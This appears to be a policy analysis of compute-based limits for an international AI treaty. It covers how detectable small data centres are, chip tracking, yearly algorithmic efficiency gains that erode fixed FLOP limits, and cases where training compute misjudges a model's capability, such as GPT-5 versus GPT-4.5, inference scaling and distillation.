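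The figure of 10,000 is based largely on one test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts images, to recognise data centres from above. It found every facility in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails. The perfect score on large sites also does not show how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake.

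Electricity records offer a second way to search, because computing sites draw power steadily through day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power demand of a 100-chip site. Inspectors could perhaps visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but there are many more above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about as much power as these smaller sites. The method also requires electricity companies to cooperate, and a government can avoid it by generating its own power.

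Deliberate concealment makes all of this worse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. As a rough upper bound, they use the number of chips with no known owner. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a company. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which leaves something like a million unaccounted for. Chips are also harder to locate than to trace to an owner, and Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15% of the total.

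Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single open-source analysis can show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but can't show that smaller sites are undetectable. They also note that intelligence agencies may do better than published research suggests, and that the effect of concealment remains very uncertain. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and does not examine whether law, business interests or national sovereignty would become obstacles before the technology does. The smallest detectable site could therefore be smaller for a well-equipped agency, or much larger in a country that is hiding one. Their result agrees fairly well with MIRI's guess that 10,000 chips are still findable and 1,000 may not be.

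### Chips and days

A detection floor tells a drafter little until it is compared with the time a site needs to break the limit. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip then performs:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 730 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This is an optimistic speed. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, whereas a chip doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% would take two and a half times as long. A cautious verifier should assume the faster speed. If larger sites work just as efficiently, the times are:

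| Limit in FLOP | 16 chips | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 20 years | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 200 years | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | 2,000 years | 320 years | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

With a limit of 10²⁴, a site just large enough to be detected could finish a forbidden run in 28 hours, possibly before a satellite had passed over on a clear day. A site with 1,000 chips, a tenth as many, looks like a supermarket from above and would need 12 days. Even a shipping container with 100 chips could finish in four months. With slower chips, the 1,000-chip site would still finish within a month.

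A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP fits the detection floor much better. An ordinary site with 10,000 chips, which satellites can barely see, reaches about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and would need almost four months to break the limit. Smaller sites need longer, but the extra time doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them. An undetected site with 5,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months.

Suppose no cheat is willing to take more than a year over one run. The smallest site that could break the limit then has 32 chips if the limit is 10²⁴, 320 if it is 10²⁵, 3,200 if it is 10²⁶ and 32,000 if it is 10²⁷. Only the last is above the detection floor, so a verifier who relied on spotting buildings could police a limit of 10²⁷, provided nobody was hiding a site. But a hidden site with 100,000 chips could break even that limit in 117 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out such a site.

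This is an advantage for Miotti and Aguirre, but it doesn't determine what the number should be. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is already dangerous, a ban on training above 10²⁷ would still allow it, however well inspectors can check compliance.

### Tracking the chips

A ban at 10²⁴ has to rely on tracking chips. Searching for buildings can serve as a backup, mainly for finding large sites, but it can't find the small sites that matter under such a low limit.

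Tracking works better at low limits because it begins at the factory, where a chip is equally visible whether it later joins 15 others or 15,000. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility, and stopping production at any factory where this is impossible. They think this could work today because so few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines that print the chips. A secret factory would be far larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

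Chips that already exist are harder to track. Scher and colleagues would look for them through compulsory reporting, distributors' sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and police investigations of suspected smuggling. They also suggest setting deadlines in stages. Sites with more than 100,000 chips might have ten days to declare themselves, and those with more than 10,000 might have another 30. The early deadlines cover sites that intelligence agencies can already check, but the later ones give governments more time to hide chips.

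The tracking also has to be very accurate. If inspectors lost track of one chip in 100,000, about 200 of the 20.2 million would be missing. Someone who gathered them in one place could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 58 days, assuming that each performs like an H100. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need about 16 years to reach it. Stray chips are unlikely to end up with one owner, so a few hundred lost by different companies are not much of a threat, but a government that keeps a few thousand off its own register is.

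Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their count may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines it at home. They would add intelligence gathering, whistleblower protection and short-notice inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If tracking new chips works, hidden stocks should matter less over time, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. The risk from old chips is therefore greatest in the first years of an agreement, and a government that starts its register before negotiations end will have fewer untraced chips to explain.

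## How efficiency gains weaken a fixed limit

Even if inspectors account for every chip, a fixed limit permits more capable models each year, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. If a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP were signed in 2027, the best legal model would be much better by 2032. Published estimates of this efficiency gain range from about 3× to about 60× a year.

### Effective compute

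Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g every year. A run of C FLOP after t years then produces as capable a model as a larger run would have produced at the start. The size of that larger run is the *effective compute*:

effective compute = C × gᵗ

With g = 3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years from now will achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would today. By the same formula, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C ÷ gᵗ FLOP after t years.

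Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates efficiency gains with two parallel lines on a graph of capability against training compute. The line for newer methods is further to the left because they need less compute to reach each level of capability. Drawing the lines as parallel assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs. Epoch AI doubts this assumption, and how long a fixed limit remains effective depends heavily on whether it is true.

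### How researchers estimated g

Early measurements came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

For language models, the usual figure is about 3× a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and the size of its training dataset D:

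error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

E is the error that remains however large the model and dataset are, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The researchers then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, and fitted the yearly increase to the results of real models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7× reduction a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2× to 6×.

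This estimate covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which one of the paper's authors calls "clearly false" in an Epoch AI post. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate much lower. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central figure of 3× but a wider interval, from 1.5× to 64×.

Other estimates of 3× or 4× are weaker independent confirmation than they seem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two besides Epoch AI's. One comes from the falling price of running open models, and the other is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

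Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6×. Most tests become too easy for new models within a year or two, so they combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k describes how much extra compute helps, and b describes the quality of the methods and data. The value of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe, within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, and it averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

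The result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The first two generations imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, but the third implies 20×, and Ho and colleagues don't know why it is so much higher. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a dozen scores on a widely used index of AI tests, the author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line showed the required compute falling by 16× a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement gave 57×, which the title rounds up to 60×.

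Matching an existing capability can be faster than developing a new one. Followers know that the capability is possible, they may have read how the leader achieved it, and they can use the leader's model to generate training data. The figures of 16× and 60× therefore indicate how soon a smaller laboratory could match an existing model, but they are a poor guide to how soon a developer under a cap could build a new capability.

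The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2× a year at one score to 30,000× at another. A reader objected in the comments that this variation made the method unreliable, and that newer models score better partly because their developers train them for such tests. Their estimates were still fairly close. The author's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, and the reader's forecast for one model implied about 13×. Both forecast the compute needed to match that model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, by 29 September 2026. It was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That date has passed, so anyone with reliable compute estimates and the 2025 version of the index can check which forecast was closer.

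Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency gains, including those from post-training, are 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Its author admits that the estimate could change from day to day. For planning, it is reasonable to assume 3× to 6× a year for progress at the leading edge and more than 10× for copying what already exists.

### What a fixed limit permits

The table shows what a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP permits over time, measured in FLOP at the efficiency of the year the parties set the limit.

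| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 6 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 7.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10³² |
| 60 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 7.8 × 10³⁴ |

The rates of 16× and 60× apply to developers following an existing model. No model has been trained with 10³² FLOP, so the bottom right corner is not a forecast.

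Even in the top row, after three years the limit permits a model that would have taken 27 times the limit to train when the parties signed. A lower limit erodes at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could legally train a model equal to it after about 15 months at g = 3, which may be before the agreement takes effect.

A fixed limit would still slow AI development considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5× a year. If g is 3, effective compute has grown about 15× a year, and a cap would reduce that to 3×. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale. The recent pace is 0.55 points a year, and a gain of that size is about the difference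 between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, a cap would cut the pace roughly in half.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests a larger effect. It finds that leading models used nearly 5,000 times more compute by the end of the period it covers, while improvements shared by all developers made training only 7.5 times more efficient. If progress depends on the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' formula, a cap on compute would have prevented about four-fifths of that progress. This calculation leaves out methods that individual developers keep to themselves.

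### When a small facility is enough

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, though nobody knows the real figure. A facility with 10,000 H100s, close to the detection floor, can perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. It could produce the dangerous model once the requirement had fallen by a factor of about 11, which takes ln 11 ÷ ln g years. The table gives this wait for three facilities, including the 16-chip group that MIRI's draft would leave undeclared.

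| Yearly gain (g) | 10,000 chips for 100 days | 1,000 chips for 100 days | 16 chips for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 years | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

These times don't include the training run itself. If the capability requires 10²⁸ FLOP instead, every entry grows by the time it takes efficiency to improve tenfold, which is 2.1 years at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 60. Cutting the limit tenfold delays the date when a given capability becomes legal by the same amount.

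The two lower rows apply only if somebody has already built such a model. This is a good reason to agree on a cap before anyone does, because followers would then have no example to copy and no model to learn from. If governments sign after a laboratory has reached the capability, they have to plan for the faster rates.

### Better chips and scattered sites

A model needs the same number of FLOP on better chips, but fewer chips can perform them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year for six decades, while Scher and Thiergart cite about 1.3×. If chip speed grew at these rates, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take between 1,300 and 2,700 in five years.

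Hernandez and Brown point out that gains in hardware and methods multiply together. With g = 3, better chips would shorten the 2.2 years in the table to between 1.6 and 1.8. With g = 60, better chips hardly matter because the methods improve so much faster.

Both hardware rates describe prices, but inspectors looking for hidden sites care more about heat. A treaty that counts H100-equivalents adjusts to faster chips automatically by allowing their owner fewer of them, but the detection floor doesn't adjust because it depends on the cooling equipment a satellite can see. If chips do more computation per watt, a site that gives off the same heat can train a larger model.

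However, a hidden site gets better chips only if someone supplies them. If governments tracked every new chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, cheaters would be stuck with old hardware and gain only from better methods, which are much easier to smuggle.

Training can also be spread over several sites. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) considers this one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would together have as many chips as one site at the detection floor, but each would look like an ordinary commercial building. If slow connections between the sites wasted half of the chips' time, the 100-day run would take 200 days. Internet providers could look for the data traffic between the sites, but Barnett warns that a competent operator might disguise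 it.

Spreading a training run over ten sites makes the sites harder to find, but the run uses at least as many FLOP as it would at one site, so the same limit still forbids it. Better training methods are a bigger problem for a treaty because they reduce the FLOP a dangerous run needs, which makes the run smaller and also puts it under the legal limit.

Barnett rates the spread of distributed training as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can buy back or move chips, but they can't make researchers forget a published method. If methods keep improving, Barnett expects limits on compute to eventually become unworkable, for instance once someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

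### Gains that need large runs

The tables assume that g stays the same after compute stops growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The 2024 estimate of about 3× a year implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

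The researchers first trained small models and removed or replaced one improvement at a time, such as the method for adjusting the parameters. Most improvements individually saved less than half of the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times more efficient, well below the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older type of network that developers used for language before 2017, and nearly all language models today use the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes larger runs.

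Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for an efficiency gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes that help more in larger runs: the move to transformers and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been as little as 20×.

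If this is right, much of the measured g came from ever larger runs, which made older inventions more effective, and a cap would end that effect. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A gain of 20× in ten years is about 1.35× a year, and at that rate the 2.2 years in the table would become eight.

A drafter shouldn't count on eight years, though. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10¹⁶ is a ten-billionth of the size allowed, and developers working just below the limit already get nearly all the benefits of the transformer. They would lose only the further gains from larger runs. Scale dependence therefore strengthens a low limit more than a high one.

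The evidence is also limited. The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The study does not test the effect of better data, and it covers methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

Some other findings count against the idea that progress requires growing training runs. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the error of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This is a fixed and very modest target. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the drop.

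Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) also credits data with more of the improvement in pretraining than model design. It compares the change in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the change in training data over roughly the same period. Patel and Han still call it naive to conclude that the work on model design hardly mattered. The older dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The newer ones draw on the whole internet, and their makers use trained classifiers to select the text that helps a model most. A cap on training runs would not prevent developers from filtering text in this way.

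### Finding methods under a cap

A cap might also slow g because researchers need compute to find new methods. Methods that work well in small experiments often disappoint in large runs. Others show their benefits only at scale, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook them. Under a cap, researchers could not test these methods above the limit.

How much a cap slows research depends on what it limits. Under a limit on single runs, developers could keep experimenting and would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work best just below the limit. A cap on total research compute would probably slow efficiency gains more, but no source measures by how much.

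Efficiency gains help the developers with the most compute as well as those trying to catch up. Suppose declared developers can use 10²⁶ FLOP and a hidden site can use 10²⁵. If both learn the new methods at the same time, the declared developers reach any given capability first, by 2.1 years at g = 3 or about seven months at g = 60. This lead gives governments some warning if someone tests the legal models. The lead is longer if the gains are larger in larger runs.

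New methods may also spread slowly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the compute needed for a given capability differs by up to 61× because of developers' proprietary technology. A hidden site without the leaders' methods could therefore be far behind. But the same gap makes a compute limit much looser for some developers than for others. At the extreme, one developer could achieve with 10²⁶ FLOP what would take another 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

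### If AI does the research

All the estimates of g come from years when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over much of that research, g could rise even while training compute stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better methods produce more capable AI, which then helps to find still better methods. They roughly estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in training compute or human labour only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but it has been rising.

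A limit can erode faster even if the loop never sustains itself. If AI doubled the speed of research, a year's progress would take six months, and g would rise from 3 to 9, or from 6 to 36. The 2.2 years in the table would fall to 1.1.

A shortage of compute or data could hold back an AI-driven acceleration in efficiency gains. An Epoch AI post argues that most models of such an acceleration ignore how much past progress came from larger training runs, and it therefore considers an explosive acceleration less likely. The post still gives a chance of about 15% that automated research would improve efficiency by a factor of 100,000 in one year. A training run at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could then achieve what previously took 10³¹. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow such an acceleration but not prevent it.

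Nobody can reliably estimate this risk yet, but it is lopsided. A lower g would make a limit last a few years longer, while a sudden jump in efficiency could make it useless within months.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

AI companies already have some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their training efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The first figure would replace outsiders' estimates, which are based on a few dozen models. The third would show whether g is about to rise.

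Epoch AI suggests repeating experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' at larger scales, measuring progress in post-training, and studying what happens to researchers who are short of compute. A government could do the first fairly cheaply by taking the best published recipe, including the data, from each year from 2023 to 2026 and using each recipe to train three models, with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI puts the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at about a million dollars, so the 12 runs would cost roughly $4.4 million, not counting staff and failed attempts.

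If the 2026 recipe beat the 2023 recipe by the same factor at all three sizes, a fixed limit would probably weaken at close to the full measured rate. If the advantage grew sharply with size, the limit would slow progress, and a lower limit would slow it more.

Once a cap was in force, the parties could also track how quickly the best legal models improved. Ho and colleagues expect gains of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year with compute held fixed. In simulations, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised an alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed, so after an alarm the parties should look more closely at the new models before changing the limit.

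## Where training compute misjudges danger

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve, but it also misclassifies some models from the day it takes effect. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do and how much harm they could cause. Wherever the parties set the limit, some dangerous systems may fall below it and some harmless ones above it.

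*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) traces these errors to a chain of three correlations. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. None is perfect, and the imperfections add up. If each correlation were 0.9 and the errors were unrelated, compute and risk would correlate at 0.9³, or about 0.73. If each were 0.7, the result would be about 0.34. These numbers are illustrative, since risk has no agreed unit.

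Risk depends on a model's capability, but also on its safety training, how many people want to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society copes with attacks and accidents. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a compute threshold treats two models that take the same FLOP as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

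In an essay that calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", Hooker argues that much of the recent gain in capability comes from outside the main training run, that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified the threshold it chose. Hooker wrote the essay while heading the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, according to the company's *The Limits of Thresholds*.

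### What the data show

Training compute and general capability are clearly correlated over a wide range of compute. Epoch AI describes the correlation as strong, and says the same of capability and release date. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, guessing scores about 25%. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

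Training compute and performance are most closely related among models from the same developer. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used them to estimate how performance rises with compute, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted.

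Models from different developers are harder to rank. The table shows nine models released between April and July 2024, with Epoch AI's compute estimates and test scores.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10²³ | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
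| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |

The model with the most compute has the highest score, and the two with the least have the lowest. Among the other six, compute predicts the ranking poorly. A limit of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned Llama 3 70B and GLM-4 while allowing both DeepSeek models, which scored higher. Across all nine models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of compute is about 0.65, so compute accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variation. The sample is small, the scores are uncertain by a few points, and the compute estimate for GLM-4 could be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, the results suggest that compute is a good guide to which of two models will score higher when their compute differs by a factor of 50 or 100, and a much less reliable one when it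 differs by a factor of ten or less.

The evidence is thinnest for the models a treaty would target. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, warns that Epoch AI's trend leaves out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because there are no compute estimates for them.

Hooker's own examples are less persuasive than these. The essay notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than 5% of the parameters. But these comparisons are of parameter counts, and a smaller model can take almost as much compute to train as a larger one. Meta used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train Llama 3 8B and 8.1 × 10²³ for the older Llama 2 70B, because the smaller model was trained on much more text. The smaller models in Hooker's pairs are also newer, so part of their advantage comes from the yearly efficiency gains.

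### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released a year after Hooker's essay, is a better example for Hooker's case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Until then, OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each full generation of GPT than for the one before.

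The explanation is post-training. Until recently, most language model developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It was also far cheaper, because post-training still used so little compute.

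Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, with the same amount of post-training. Epoch AI stresses that the factor of ten is rough and varies between tests.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because the larger project would have needed more time, experiments and training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

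A treaty limit on training compute could have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5, the more capable model. If GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute of GPT-4, as tmychow says, it took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies between 3 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶. On either estimate, a limit of 10²⁶ would have banned GPT-4.5. A model that matched it at the costs in Epoch AI's illustration would have needed only about a ninth of the compute, or 2 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit would have allowed it. GPT-5's total is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the limit would have allowed GPT-5 itself.

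GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5, so some of its advantage may be due to newer methods. Newer methods can't explain another comparison. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model released several months earlier. This is an outsider's view of what OpenAI thought, but it shows that the largest model of its time may not be the best at a task that matters for security.

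Critics can conclude only so much from GPT-5, because the estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A cap on research compute might therefore have restrained GPT-5 where a cap on single runs would not.

The reversal may also be temporary. Post-training compute has been growing so fast that it will soon make up a large part of the total, and tripling it will then take nearly as much additional compute as tripling everything. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. But the reversal can happen again whenever researchers find a new method that improves models and initially uses little compute.

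### Computation after training

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought, or produce many answers and select the best. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra's score with the same harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending largely on how much reasoning the testers allowed, although its training compute was unchanged.

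Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for converting this into training compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pre-training, and Ord uses 0.7 as a central figure:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

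For a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule gives these equivalents:

| Extra inference per task | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 100 times | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 times | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |

Pistillo and Villalobos give similar figures. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute, and that in mathematics and coding, developers can increase inference compute much further before the gains run out. Their figures are only partly independent of Ord's, because he relies on earlier work by Villalobos.

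The table overstates the benefits of extra inference in some ways. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more compute is useless, although developers have been raising that plateau quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most where solutions are easy to check, as in some mathematics and programming. A model can test whether a hacking tool works and try again if it fails. A plan that depends on laboratory work is much harder to check, so extra inference should help less.

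*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the thresholds in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none imposes a duty based on inference, though the EU does count the inference used to produce training data. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking inference into account when calculating compute thresholds. Ord sees a problem with this because a threshold is meant to identify dangerous models. A threshold that combined training and inference would also depend on what each user does with a model, so the same model could be legal for one customer and illegal for another.

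### Fine-tuning and borrowed knowledge

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. According to Heim and Koessler, post-training as a whole can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. The counting rule can include all of this compute and still miss most of the effect. If fine-tuning adds 1% to the compute of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model stays under a limit of 10²⁶, even if it now performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁶ or more. Fine-tuning usually improves narrow skills more than general ability.

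Heim and Koessler suggest excluding post-training compute from the count, since scaling laws describe pre-training, and setting a lower threshold to allow for the improvement expected from post-training. They suggest a margin of about a factor of ten. Excluding post-training was reasonable in 2024, when they put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, but it would now leave much of the compute in some training runs uncounted. Drafters can count post-training compute and still keep the margin.

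A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. In experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also mention Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth as much compute to train as ChatGPT. Distillation also has variants for reinforcement learning, such as "kickstarting", in which the student model starts by following its teacher but can surpass it.

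Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, so it is a serious gap if the parties want to keep more actors from gaining a known capability. Training the student can take far less compute than the limit allows, and the teacher may be legal, as models released before an agreement would be under MIRI's draft. Counting the teacher's compute helps only when the teacher and the student come from the same developer or country. To close the rest of the gap, the parties would need to restrict access to the strongest existing models.

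Hooker also notes that none of the current rules specify whether a developer should add up the compute of several models working together in one system. The addition is easy, but the total would change depending on which models were connected at the time.

### Specialised models

Both kinds of error occur in biology. Heim and Koessler distinguish between large language models trained on biological data and narrow tools for tasks such as predicting protein shapes. In 2024, the narrow tools generally used about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data mattered much more. It is not well established that more compute makes these tools more capable, so compute may be a poor guide to their risk even within biology.

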